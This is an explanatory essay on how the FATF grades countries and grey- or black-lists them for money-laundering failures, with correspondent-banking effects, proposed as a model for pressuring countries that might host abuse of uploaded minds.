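# Financial Action Task Force Blacklisting as a Model for Pressuring Countries That Host Abuse of Uploaded Minds

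## The FATF, uploaded minds and the problem of havens

Money laundering disguises criminal proceeds as lawful income. A drug trafficker might pass cash off as a restaurant's takings, move it through companies in several countries, and then use it to buy a house. This depends on finding, somewhere along the route, a bank that does not check who its customers are or a government that does not require it to. One lax country therefore makes every other country's rules much less effective, because criminals can send their money through it instead.

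The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, created it at a summit in Paris in 1989 with 16 members. It now has 40 members (38 countries or territories and two regional organisations) and has suspended Russia. Nine regional partner bodies carry its standards to most of the rest of the world. The FATF began with drug money, added terrorist financing to its mandate in 2001 and later took on the financing of weapons proliferation. Its standards are recommendations that each country has to turn into national law itself. The FATF cannot legislate for countries or fine those that ignore it.

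The FATF can publish two lists of countries. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", covers countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have agreed to an action plan for closing them. The black list, officially high-risk jurisdictions "subject to a call for action", covers the worst cases, and the FATF may ask all states to restrict dealings with them.

The lists do not bind banks, but banks still move business away from listed countries, and many of their governments change their laws to get off the lists. That record appeals to people worried about other activities that one permissive country could host for the whole world. One example would be the unlawful copying or torture of uploaded minds, which is not yet possible.

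### Uploads, and how far off they are

An upload is a working computer emulation of a particular person's brain. "Digital mind" is a broader term for any computer system with experiences or interests that matter morally, which could include an AI built from scratch.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this test, even a very accurate chatbot imitation of a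 dead relative is not an upload.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. This rests on the contested view that the right computation produces experience whatever hardware it runs on. If that view is wrong, uploads cannot be tortured, and most of the case for protecting them fails. Any argument for pressuring havens has to assume that the view is right, or at least likely enough to act on.

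Nobody has uploaded a person. The closest work is on fruit flies, and even there the claims have exceeded the results. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, with a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. The model covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Carboncopies, a foundation in the brain-emulation field, disputed the announcement in a statement titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

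The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант analysed the demonstration in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"). Eon had joined existing components into a closed loop: a published wiring map, a published model of how the neurons fire, a model of the fly's vision and a simulated body. The weak point was the link between neurons and legs. No one has measured how a fly's motor neurons move its muscles, so the engineers designed that step and partly trained it. By mid-October, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the integration.

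Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed why the link between brain and body matters. In *The digital sphinx*, they used a small trained network to connect the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. The fly walked with well-coordinated legs. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated the brain behind it.

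In the autumn, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) published a more careful study, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran the wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord as an untrained network of 172,433 simulated neurons. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping only how many each neuron had and whether they excited or inhibited. The wiring alone seemed to produce navigation. In November, however, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt a published odour-navigation loop of this kind and traced its success to a hand-written steering rule that took a single number from the network.

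In his own experiments, he ran two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, in simulated bodies. Sugar made the proboscis extend, the legs resisted a push, and command neurons could throttle and steer flight. But the fly tipped over when it tried to walk on six legs, and it was unstable in the air. Walking and stable flight each needed an engineered controller, which the simulated neurons could command but not replace. So running the best-mapped brain of any animal with complex behaviour produces reflexes and rhythms, but not the full behaviour of a fly.

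Part of the reason is that a wiring map records which neurons touch and how often, but omits the strength of each contact, how learning changes it, and the chemical signals that switch a circuit between quite different behaviours. In humans, the missing information presumably includes much of what makes each person who they are.

The human brain is also far larger than any tissue reconstructed so far. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In humans, it is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 neurons that people have fully checked among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in that human sample. The natural way to find out whether an emulation is faithful would be to record every neuron in a brain at once, but no existing method can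 do this even for a small animal.

Forecasts are therefore long. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the 2025 report's co-authors expects many of his readers to live to see a human brain running on a computer, in the next few decades rather than the next few years. He thinks recent advances would allow someone to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with billions of dollars in a 2023 estimate. Even on that timeline, Eon's two-year target for a working mouse looks implausible. The Allen Institute also says "likely a few decades away", but it took part in the same report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent.

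### Why one permissive country matters

Suppose human uploads exist and most countries forbid copying or running one without consent. A thief who obtains the file of someone's brain could still do either in a country that does not enforce such a rule.

Moving the file would be easier than most trafficking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which fits on a portable drive. That is 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, a human brain of some 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would take one to two and a half days to transfer over a 100-gigabit connection. This is rough arithmetic about a technology that does not exist, and a more detailed emulation would be larger, but a border would not be much of an obstacle at any plausible size.

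Brain data already spread quickly. A team from Google and the Janelia research campus released the map of the male fly's nervous system in September 2026 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals*), and software engineers promptly had it running the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Those data were public and the game was a joke, but a stolen human file would travel over the same networks, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

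Once the file is in the haven, the scale of the harm depends more on hardware than on the number of people whose files were stolen. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same mind contain twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time depends on the speed of the computation. On those assumptions, a host who runs a thousand copies at ten times normal speed produces ten thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Running a human brain faster than real time is a further assumption, since even simplified models of mammalian brains strain today's computers at normal speed. If it holds, a haven that reforms after two or three years may do so too late for most of its victims.

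A trafficked worker can sometimes run away or get a message to a neighbour, but an upload cannot leave the machine or contact anyone outside unless the host provides a way. Bostrom and Shulman observe that someone could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill digital minds unseen inside a computer, and that software piracy may then amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They conclude that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house such minds, including privately owned computers. Among other measures, they suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to the machine, report any crime and then discard all other memories of the visit. They also acknowledge that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

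All of this depends on a government being willing to send inspectors. If it is unwilling, other states can only influence it from outside.

### Who the hosts would be

A host is whoever operates the computers that store or run an upload. Hosts would differ in their motives and in how much they depend on the outside world.

A business might sell the abuse itself, charging customers to torment an upload or do as they like with it. Bostrom and Shulman evidently think such demand is conceivable, since they include a rule against creating suffering minds for entertainment. A firm like this in a small haven would depend mostly on customers abroad.

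An employer of stolen copies has a more ordinary aim, which is profit. It runs many copies of, say, a gifted programmer's upload, pays none of them and sells the code. Cruelty is a by-product of working them without rest or resetting them when they object. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay from the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, gives reason to expect this in lawful markets too, because by default companies would maximise profit whatever the effect on the minds doing the work, and consumers would mostly ignore the matter. Products made by stolen copies would look like any others, so a buyer in a country with strict laws might never learn where they came from.

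A private individual with enough hardware at home could keep an upload out of cruelty, obsession or revenge, with no interest in money. He would sell nothing, and once he had the file he would need little from other people except electricity.

A state can also be a host. A security service could interrogate a copy of a dissident thousands of times, trying a different approach each time, and Bostrom and Shulman list government coercion to instil loyalty among the dangers of minds that others can edit. A haven is at fault for failing to police other hosts, but when a government runs the machines itself, the only people to police are its own officials, and demanding better laws would not address the problem.

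### The displacement worry

Writers on digital minds have noticed that such activity could move elsewhere. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, from the same newsletter, distinguishes rules that would prevent the creation of digital minds, rules that would protect existing ones, and rules that would bring them into society as holders of legal rights. It raises the possibility that a local preventive ban would "merely drive AI developers to create digital minds in other jurisdictions", and it extends this concern to protective rules. There is also a worry that if regulators penalise systems that show certain signs of being a digital mind, developers will have a reason to hide or remove those signs without changing whatever matters morally.

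The essay presents displacement as a risk but has no cases to cite, since no country yet has such rules. It is also about AI developers, who have to consider offices, staff and investors before they relocate. A thief with a brain file has much less to move, so if displacement is a real risk with developers, it is probably a greater one with people who abuse uploads. *Ten arguments* points out that digital minds will be cheap to copy but not necessarily cheap to protect, and that competition tends to erode costly protections. A country that skips the cost of protection could attract business, which gives some governments a motive to become havens deliberately, not just through neglect.

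Both essays leave open how other countries should respond to such a government. No one appears to have published a proposal to grade and list countries over their treatment of uploads, as the FATF does over money laundering, though the writing on digital minds is new and scattered, and an obscure proposal could easily exist. *Ten arguments* starts from the premise that governance of digital minds does not yet exist. For now, anyone designing such a list would have to work from how the FATF's own lists operate and guess at the rest.

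## How countries are graded and put on the lists

The FATF has run two listing systems. The first lasted from 2000 to 2006 and applied only to countries outside the organisation. The current one dates from 2010 and starts from graded reports on every country, including FATF members. A government normally has a year to fix its problems before the FATF lists the country.

### The first blacklist

In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". They covered loopholes in financial regulation (anonymous bank accounts, for example), company laws that let owners stay hidden, refusal to help foreign investigators, and a lack of money or staff to fight money laundering. That June it listed 15 places, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. In all,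 it reviewed 47 countries and territories and listed 23.

None of the 47 was a member at the time. The FATF did not list members with weak laws, though it pressed them in other ways. In 2000, for example, it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts. The listed countries had also had no part in writing the criteria. When the FATF asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to help assess countries against its standards, many of their member governments objected to working alongside such a coercive exercise. In 2002 the two institutions agreed to a trial of joint assessments, on the understanding that the FATF would not begin another round of naming countries during the trial.

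The FATF never began another round. Governments already on the list passed new laws and came off one by one, with Myanmar the last to leave in October 2006. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the FATF to resume publicly naming countries, and it published the first grey and black lists in February 2010.

FATF membership no longer keeps a country off the lists. The FATF grey-listed three of its members, Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and has since removed all three. These listings partly answer the old complaint about double standards, although members still write the standards that non-members have to follow.

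### What the FATF grades

In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries review one country against the FATF standards and give it two sets of grades.

The first set covers technical compliance, which is whether the country has the laws and institutions that the standards require. The FATF's 40 Recommendations require a country, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to oblige its banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Assessors decide how far the country meets each criterion under a Recommendation, then rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with the Recommendation as a whole.

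The other set covers effectiveness, which is whether those laws and institutions work in practice. Assessors use evidence such as statistics and case files to rate the country high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "Immediate Outcomes". One outcome is that the authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute the people responsible, and another is that criminals lose their proceeds.

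A country's ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness can differ widely. For example, a country with an excellent confiscation law that its prosecutors never use could be rated compliant with the Recommendation on confiscation but low on effectiveness for the matching outcome.

### How an evaluation proceeds

The FATF describes each step in the October 2024 edition of its procedures (FATF, 2024). It has amended them since, most recently in June 2026, so a few details may have changed.

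The country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary, the meeting held three times a year where all members make the FATF's decisions. The secretariat then assembles a team of five or six assessors from governments that volunteer them, including at least one lawyer, one financial specialist and one person from law enforcement. Every member has to supply experts, and any member that has not supplied its share by the end of the round in 2031 will have to pay instead.

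Seven months before the assessors visit, the country submits an account of its laws and the laundering risks it faces. At the same time, the secretariat asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with their investigations. These governments can report problems that the country might not volunteer, such as a registry that kept foreign police waiting two years for an answer. The country sees the feedback and can respond to it.

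The team then decides which areas to concentrate on. A country with a large property market and few casinos might agree with the assessors to spend more of the visit on estate agents, but the team makes the final decision. The team also reviews the country's laws remotely. About four months before the visit, the country submits its evidence on the 11 outcomes. Three months before the visit, it receives a second draft of the legal review with preliminary ratings. The burden of proof is on the country throughout. If it keeps no statistics on prosecutions, for example, it will struggle to show that its prosecutors are effective.

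The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days. Assessors spend nine or ten of these meeting ministries, police, regulators, banks and other businesses. They can see private firms without a government official in the room if they think an official's presence would inhibit the discussion. They spend another two or three days drafting the report and agreeing preliminary ratings among themselves, and they leave the government a written summary of their main findings.

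Only laws in force by the end of the assessors' visit count towards the ratings. A bill still before parliament cannot improve a country's grade, so many countries hurry to legislate in the months before the visit.

At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary discusses the report, and most of that time is spent arguing over the text. The country comments on two full drafts. Three outside reviewers, from countries other than the assessors', check the second draft for errors and for consistency with earlier reports, but cannot change it. The assessors and the government meet in person at least nine weeks before the plenary to settle what they can. Six weeks before the plenary, all delegations receive the draft, and the chairs of a working group choose the disputes that most need discussion, usually five and at most seven.

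The plenary normally spends three or four hours on each country. It can change a rating or any other part of the text, but only by consensus, so a government unhappy with its grade has to persuade the whole plenary. The final report belongs to the FATF as a body, not to the assessors who wrote it.

After a report is adopted, every delegation and regional body has two weeks to flag serious problems with its quality or consistency. If at least two of them raise the same problem, the report can go back for further review. Otherwise the FATF ordinarily publishes it within six weeks of adoption.

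A regional body usually evaluates countries outside the FATF's own membership, following the common rules in FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023). The IMF and the World Bank also lead a few evaluations. Dividing the work makes it possible to grade some 200 jurisdictions, but it requires dozens of teams to apply the same four-point scales consistently. The layers of review are meant to limit the differences between teams, but they probably do not remove them.

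### What the fifth round changed

The FATF evaluates countries in rounds and began the fifth in 2024. Earlier rounds took ten years on average (FATF, 2022), and the fifth should take six. Under the old timetable, a country that dismantled its controls soon after a good report could have kept its good grades for most of a decade.

The order in which countries are assessed now depends on the age of their last report, the seriousness of their risks and the size of their economies and financial sectors. The FATF adopted its first two reports of the round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF 2025).

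At the plenary, each country now also receives a list of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for each outcome on which it did badly. It has three years to carry them out. If it fails, it will "automatically face a range of measures", according to the organisation's published procedures (FATF, 2022). For a member, these begin with a high-level mission to its ministers and can escalate to a public statement that it does not comply with the standards. Suspension from the FATF is the last resort.

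A country with good grades reports on its own progress after three years, and nobody analyses its claims about effectiveness. A country with weaker grades goes into "enhanced follow-up", in which experts from other countries check its claims. The weakest cases go to a separate body that manages the lists.

### The ratings that trigger referral

That body is the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG). Under the FATF procedures, the plenary refers a country to it if the evaluation produces any one of these results:

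- The country is partially compliant or non-compliant with 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It is partially compliant or non-compliant with three or more of six core Recommendations: 3 (making money laundering a crime), 5 (making terrorist financing a crime), 6 (freezing terrorists' assets), 10 (identifying customers), 11 (keeping records) and 20 (reporting suspicious transactions).
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
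- Its effectiveness is low on six or more of the 11 outcomes.

In the fourth round the first threshold was 20 Recommendations, so the new one applies to more countries. Because of the effectiveness thresholds, a country could comply fully with all 40 Recommendations and still face referral if its police and courts did little to enforce them. A country with moderate effectiveness on all 11 outcomes and no serious gaps in its laws would not be referred, because none of its outcomes is low.

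Any government in the FATF or a regional body can also nominate a country for review if it has direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem, such as laws that fall well short of the standards or a persistent failure to help foreign investigators. The FATF also reviews any country that refuses to take part in the system or does not publish its report in good time, so a government cannot avoid review by keeping the assessors out.

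### Which countries take priority

Many poor countries would fail these tests. FATF President Giles Thomson told reporters in October 2026 that 84% of the effectiveness ratings given to the world's least developed countries are low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country with that average would score low on about nine of the 11 outcomes, and six low scores are enough for referral.

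The FATF therefore filters the referrals. Under rules it revised in 2024, the ICRG actively reviews a country only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It is an FATF member.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
- It has more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy.

The last figure used to be $5 billion. The ICRG can leave a least developed country above the new threshold out of active review if it agrees by consensus that the country poses no significant risk. If it does review the country, it normally allows two years for improvements instead of one.

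Countries that fail the evaluation but fall outside the filter go into a pool, where their regional body follows their progress. The ICRG can move any of them into active review at any time. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that the plenary agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so that these countries can start with the most important reforms.

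The reasoning is that a country with a small financial sector can do only limited damage to the world's banks. This is generally sensible, but there have been exceptions. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that was on the first blacklist, had licensed some 400 banks with no real presence there, and a Russian central bank official claimed that $70 billion had passed through them in 1998 alone. Broad money, which measures domestic deposits, would have excluded most of that sum.

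This filter would be an even greater problem for a list of upload havens, because a small country with one large data centre might matter more than a big economy with none.

### From referral to the grey list

Once the plenary has referred a country and found that it meets the filter, an observation period begins, generally lasting 12 months. The evaluation report is already public or soon will be, but the country is on neither list. If it addresses all or nearly all of its key recommended actions during this period, it leaves the process without being listed. The observation period may therefore be the best time for a government that cares about its reputation to act.

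At the end of the period, a regional group of experts known as a joint group examines what the country has done. If gaps remain, the group works in consultation with the government to draw up an action plan with deadlines. The FATF then asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan. Once the government agrees and the plenary adopts the plan, the FATF puts the country on the grey list.

In its public statement, the FATF records the country's commitment and describes the remaining gaps. It does not ask anyone to restrict dealings with the country, and National Law Review (2026) points out that the FATF expressly rejects the idea that banks must apply extra checks to every customer connected with a listed country.

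The voting rules make it hard for a country's allies to protect it. If the joint group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus. If the group cannot agree, the question goes to the ICRG and then to the plenary, and the existing position stands unless the plenary reaches consensus. But the plenary must also reach consensus to adopt any public statement, so political influence could still matter at the last stage.

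A country that takes the ordinary route reaches the grey list in close to three years. Preparing and adopting the evaluation takes about 18 months, and the observation period takes another 12. The joint group and the ICRG then need time to review the results and agree on a plan. A nominated country skips the observation period, which can save a year. Even so, uploads running at ten times normal speed could live through two decades or more before the country hosting them was grey-listed.

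### Escalation and countermeasures

A grey-listed country reports on its progress at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it falls behind on most of its plan. About a year after the country makes its commitment, the ICRG reviews its overall progress and can find it insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most of its actions or has stopped cooperating.

The FATF can then issue a separate statement asking its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence to dealings with the country. This means closer checks than usual, such as asking where a customer's money came from or requiring a senior manager to approve the account. The countries named in these statements make up the black list. A country whose government refuses to commit to an action plan can be put on the black list without first being on the grey list.

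If the country still does not act, the FATF may call for countermeasures. These are restrictions on dealings with a country that the FATF asks all states to impose in the worst cases. Their basis is Recommendation 19, which requires every state to be able to impose them when the FATF calls for it, and also on its own initiative. The FATF's note on that Recommendation gives examples of what a state could do:

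- make its banks report transactions with the country systematically
- refuse to let the country's banks open branches or subsidiaries
- forbid its own banks to open branches there
- limit business relationships or transactions with the country or with people in it
- make its banks review their accounts for the country's banks and close them if necessary

States can choose among these measures and are supposed to match them to the risk. A call for countermeasures can therefore lead one state to impose a near-complete ban and another to require extra paperwork. Such a call is weaker than a United Nations Security Council sanctions resolution, which specifies what every state must do. But the FATF can issue one without going through the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

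### How a country gets off

When a joint group finds that a country has completed its action plan, the ICRG recommends a visit to confirm this. At least five people go, normally for two days. They meet officials, private firms and a minister, and must be satisfied that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. If the ICRG accepts their report, the plenary takes the country off the list at its next meeting.

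The two-day inspection is short compared with a full evaluation, which takes two or three weeks. The team checks only the items in the plan, and its members already know the country from following its file for months or years. But in two days they can hardly test whether prosecutors will still be bringing cases in three years, so that has to wait for the next mutual evaluation.

### Côte d'Ivoire, 2024 to 2026

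Côte d'Ivoire is not an FATF member. Its regional body, the Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa (GIABA), adopted the country's evaluation in 2023 under the fourth round's rules. The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024, after identifying weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions (allAfrica, 2026).

The government agreed to an action plan that covered financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. Over the following 20 months, it strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns companies, and cooperated more with foreign investigators. Its police and prosecutors made more use of financial intelligence (leads from banks' reports of suspicious transactions) and brought more money laundering and terrorist financing cases.

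On 19 June 2026, at the fifth plenary after the listing, the FATF found that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan, which allowed the visit to go ahead. The team reported back in time for the next plenary, and on 30 October 2026 the FATF removed the country from the list, two years and five days after adding it.

Three other countries left the list on the same day, all after longer stays. Monaco had been listed since June 2024, Bulgaria since October 2023 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo since October 2022. All four countries had completed their plans within the agreed timeframes, according to the FATF statement that The Tribune carried. Since their plans and starting points also differed, a longer stay does not necessarily mean that a government tried less hard.

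The Ivorian reforms included new powers and greater use of them, which the effectiveness grades are supposed to encourage. allAfrica gives no figures for the investigations or prosecutions, so the size of the increase is unclear. If a country starts from a handful of cases a year, a few more will look like rapid growth. Côte d'Ivoire will continue to work with GIABA, and its next evaluation will test the reforms better than the visit that got it off the list.

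### The lists after October 2026

The grey list has 18 jurisdictions. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 in June, and the October plenary removed four and added none.

| List | Countries and territories | What the FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
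| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen | No special restrictions; banks can take the listing into account when they assess risk |

The grey list changes quickly. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined it in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to U.S. Treasury (2026). The black list has not changed since Myanmar joined it in October 2022.

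Two countries could face stricter measures at the next plenary, in February 2027. The FATF has warned that it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar unless the country makes further progress, particularly on the fraud and cyber-scam operations based there. It has also warned Vietnam, which is behind on its action plan, that it will consider next steps unless the country shows tangible improvements by then. It has not specified those steps, but under its procedures insufficient progress can lead to a call for enhanced due diligence, which would put Vietnam on the black list.

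No FATF member is on either list, although the listed jurisdictions include Kuwait, which belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, itself a member, and the Virgin Islands, a British territory. This does not prove favouritism, because members tend to be richer and to have had longer to build up their controls, and the FATF requires a satisfactory evaluation before it admits a country. Still, it means the governments that decide on the lists currently face few of the consequences of being on them.

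### The evaluation of the United States

The FATF plenary approved evaluations of the United States and Mexico at its meeting of 28 to 30 October 2026. By early November, the FATF had not published the US evaluation. The Tribune and Infobae's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026) reported that publication would follow in December, after the usual quality review. An earlier Money Laundering Bulletin article, *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, had forecast publication in 2027.

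A December publication date does not indicate a dispute, because six weeks after the plenary is 11 December. Reports can also take longer without any announced controversy. For example, the June plenary adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye, and FATF (2026) scheduled their publication for September or October.

Until the new report appears, the most recent ratings are from 2024, and they cover only technical compliance. That year the FATF upgraded the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24, which deals with the ownership of companies. After the upgrade, the country was compliant with 9 Recommendations, largely compliant with 23, partially compliant with 5 and non-compliant with 3, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). The eight partially compliant and non-compliant ratings are well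 below the 15 that would trigger a referral by number alone, but under the fifth round's rules a single non-compliant rating is enough for enhanced follow-up.

The United States could get worse ratings in 2026. Its 2024 upgrade rested in large part on a new duty to report company owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing that duty against American citizens and domestic companies. One lower rating would not bring the country near the threshold for technical compliance, and referral on effectiveness would need at least two low outcomes. If it did reach a threshold, it would automatically take priority because it is an FATF member. Putting it on the grey list would still require consensus in a plenary where it and many of its allies have seats.

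## Why banks act on a list that carries no sanctions

The FATF can embarrass a government but has no power to close bank accounts. Banks close them, largely because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. The regulators' rules apply most heavily to cross-border payments.

### One payment through New York

Suppose a furniture maker in Laos, which is on the grey list, owes $40,000 to a machinery supplier in Türkiye. The furniture maker's bank has no branch in the United States, so it cannot make dollar payments on its own. It keeps a dollar account at a correspondent bank in New York. A correspondent bank holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them in currencies or countries where they cannot make payments themselves.

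The payment then goes through four steps:

1. The furniture maker instructs the Laotian bank, which takes the money from his account.
2. The Laotian bank sends the New York bank a message asking it to pay the supplier's bank in Istanbul.
3. The New York bank checks the names in the message against sanctions lists. It takes $40,000 out of the Laotian bank's account and adds it to the account that the Istanbul bank also keeps there.
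4. The Istanbul bank credits the supplier.

Each bank answers to a different government. Only the Laotian bank has met the furniture maker, and its regulator can punish it if he turns out to be a front for drug traffickers. The Istanbul bank has similar duties towards the supplier under Turkish law. The New York bank has met neither trader, and both are abroad, but it still has to follow American law.

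According to National Law Review, that law requires it to assess the foreign bank's business, the purpose of the account, and the quality of anti-money-laundering regulation and supervision in the foreign bank's country. It must also watch for suspicious transactions. If a payment breaches American sanctions, the bank can be liable even if it did not know, so the bank that knows least about the customer may face the largest penalty.

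A bank that underestimates a country's risk can face a large fine. In 2012 the US government fined HSBC $1.9 billion, as the political scientist Julia Morse notes in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (2020). For several years HSBC's American arm had put Mexico in its lowest risk category, and it failed to monitor huge sums arriving from its Mexican affiliate. According to guidance from the Bank for International Settlements, weak controls can also lead other institutions to withdraw their funding from a bank, and can result in legal claims, investigations and frozen assets.

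### What changes when a country is listed

National authorities pass each new list on to the firms they supervise. After the October 2025 plenary, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) advised banks to reflect changes to the lists in their checks on correspondent accounts, according to GRC Report's *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady*. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, circulated the February 2026 lists in its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged firms to consider the June 2026 grey list when assessing customers and transactions.

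A bank often responds to a listing first by raising the risk scores of its customers in that country. Compliance software typically gives each customer a score, and the customer's country is one of the inputs. Suppose a New York bank has a Laotian bank as a customer and treats any score above 65 out of 100 as high risk. On the day Laos is listed, the New York bank's staff raise the country's risk rating, and the Laotian bank's score goes from 55 to 70 although its own conduct has not changed.

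The New York bank might now review the account every year instead of every three years. It might have staff check any payment over $10,000, down from $50,000, and lower the limit on daily payments until the review is finished. The furniture maker may notice only that his payment takes a week instead of two days, because someone in New York wants to see the invoice.

The extra checks can also affect people outside Laos. National Law Review advises banks to look for indirect exposure through intermediaries and not to rely on a customer's address. For example, a bank could question a company registered in London because its owner lives in Vientiane.

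The effects of a listing may continue after a country is removed. After the October 2026 removals, the same article advised American banks to reassess the four countries but not to automatically lower the risk rating of every customer connected to them. A bank can also keep a country's risk rating high if it records its reasons.

### When an account stops paying for itself

A bank that keeps an account open on the day of the listing may still close it at the next review, because checking the account costs more than it earns. Morse cites an International Chamber of Commerce estimate that the cost of maintaining a basic correspondent relationship rose from about €15,000 to €75,000, mainly because of compliance. Suppose these are yearly costs, and the New York bank earns €15 on each of the 6,000 payments the Laotian bank sends in a year. At the higher cost, the New York bank makes €15,000 a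 year on the account. If the listing adds €25,000 in checks, it loses €10,000 a year.

| | Yearly fees | Yearly cost of the account | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the older cost | €90,000 | €15,000 | €75,000 profit |
| At the newer cost | €90,000 | €75,000 | €15,000 profit |
| After the listing | €90,000 | €100,000 | €10,000 loss |

The account was already barely worth keeping, and the listing made it unprofitable. A larger Laotian bank that sent 60,000 payments a year would bring in €900,000 and would probably keep its account, even if its controls were worse.

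The New York bank also has to consider the chance of a fine. If it thinks the account carries a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a €500 million penalty, the expected cost is €50,000 a year, more than three times the account's annual profit before the listing.

The bank could keep the account by raising its fee from €15 to €25 a payment, which would just cover the checks and the expected penalty. Some banks presumably do this. But a compliance department may not want to defend a risky account that only breaks even, and the Laotian bank may not be able to afford the higher fee.

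If the New York bank has accounts for five small Laotian banks, it has to investigate all five to find out which are well run, and it may find it cheaper to close every account. This is called de-risking, which means dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. It can harm banks that have done nothing wrong. Morse quotes a World Trade Organization working group, which reported that customer-checking rules had forced out small African banks "despite their impeccable due diligence records".

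The FATF's lists are only one cause of de-risking. In a 2015 World Bank survey that Morse cites, 75% of large global banks said they had withdrawn from correspondent relationships. Many of the countries affected were not listed. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators also made banks hold more cash and count guarantees as part of their exposure, which made business with small foreign banks less attractive. A listing is more likely to make a bank close an account that was already marginal than one that was profitable.

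### The list as a shared signal

This arithmetic might lead one bank to leave, and Morse's theory of market enforcement explains why many might leave at around the same time. Market enforcement is her term for the pressure that banks and investors put on a listed country without any order from the FATF.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) sets out a theory of why banks act on such a list. The theory applies only when banks regard the body that publishes the list as a credible judge and the listed countries are competing for money that could go elsewhere. The list then gives banks information about risk and steadies their expectations of how the market will react.

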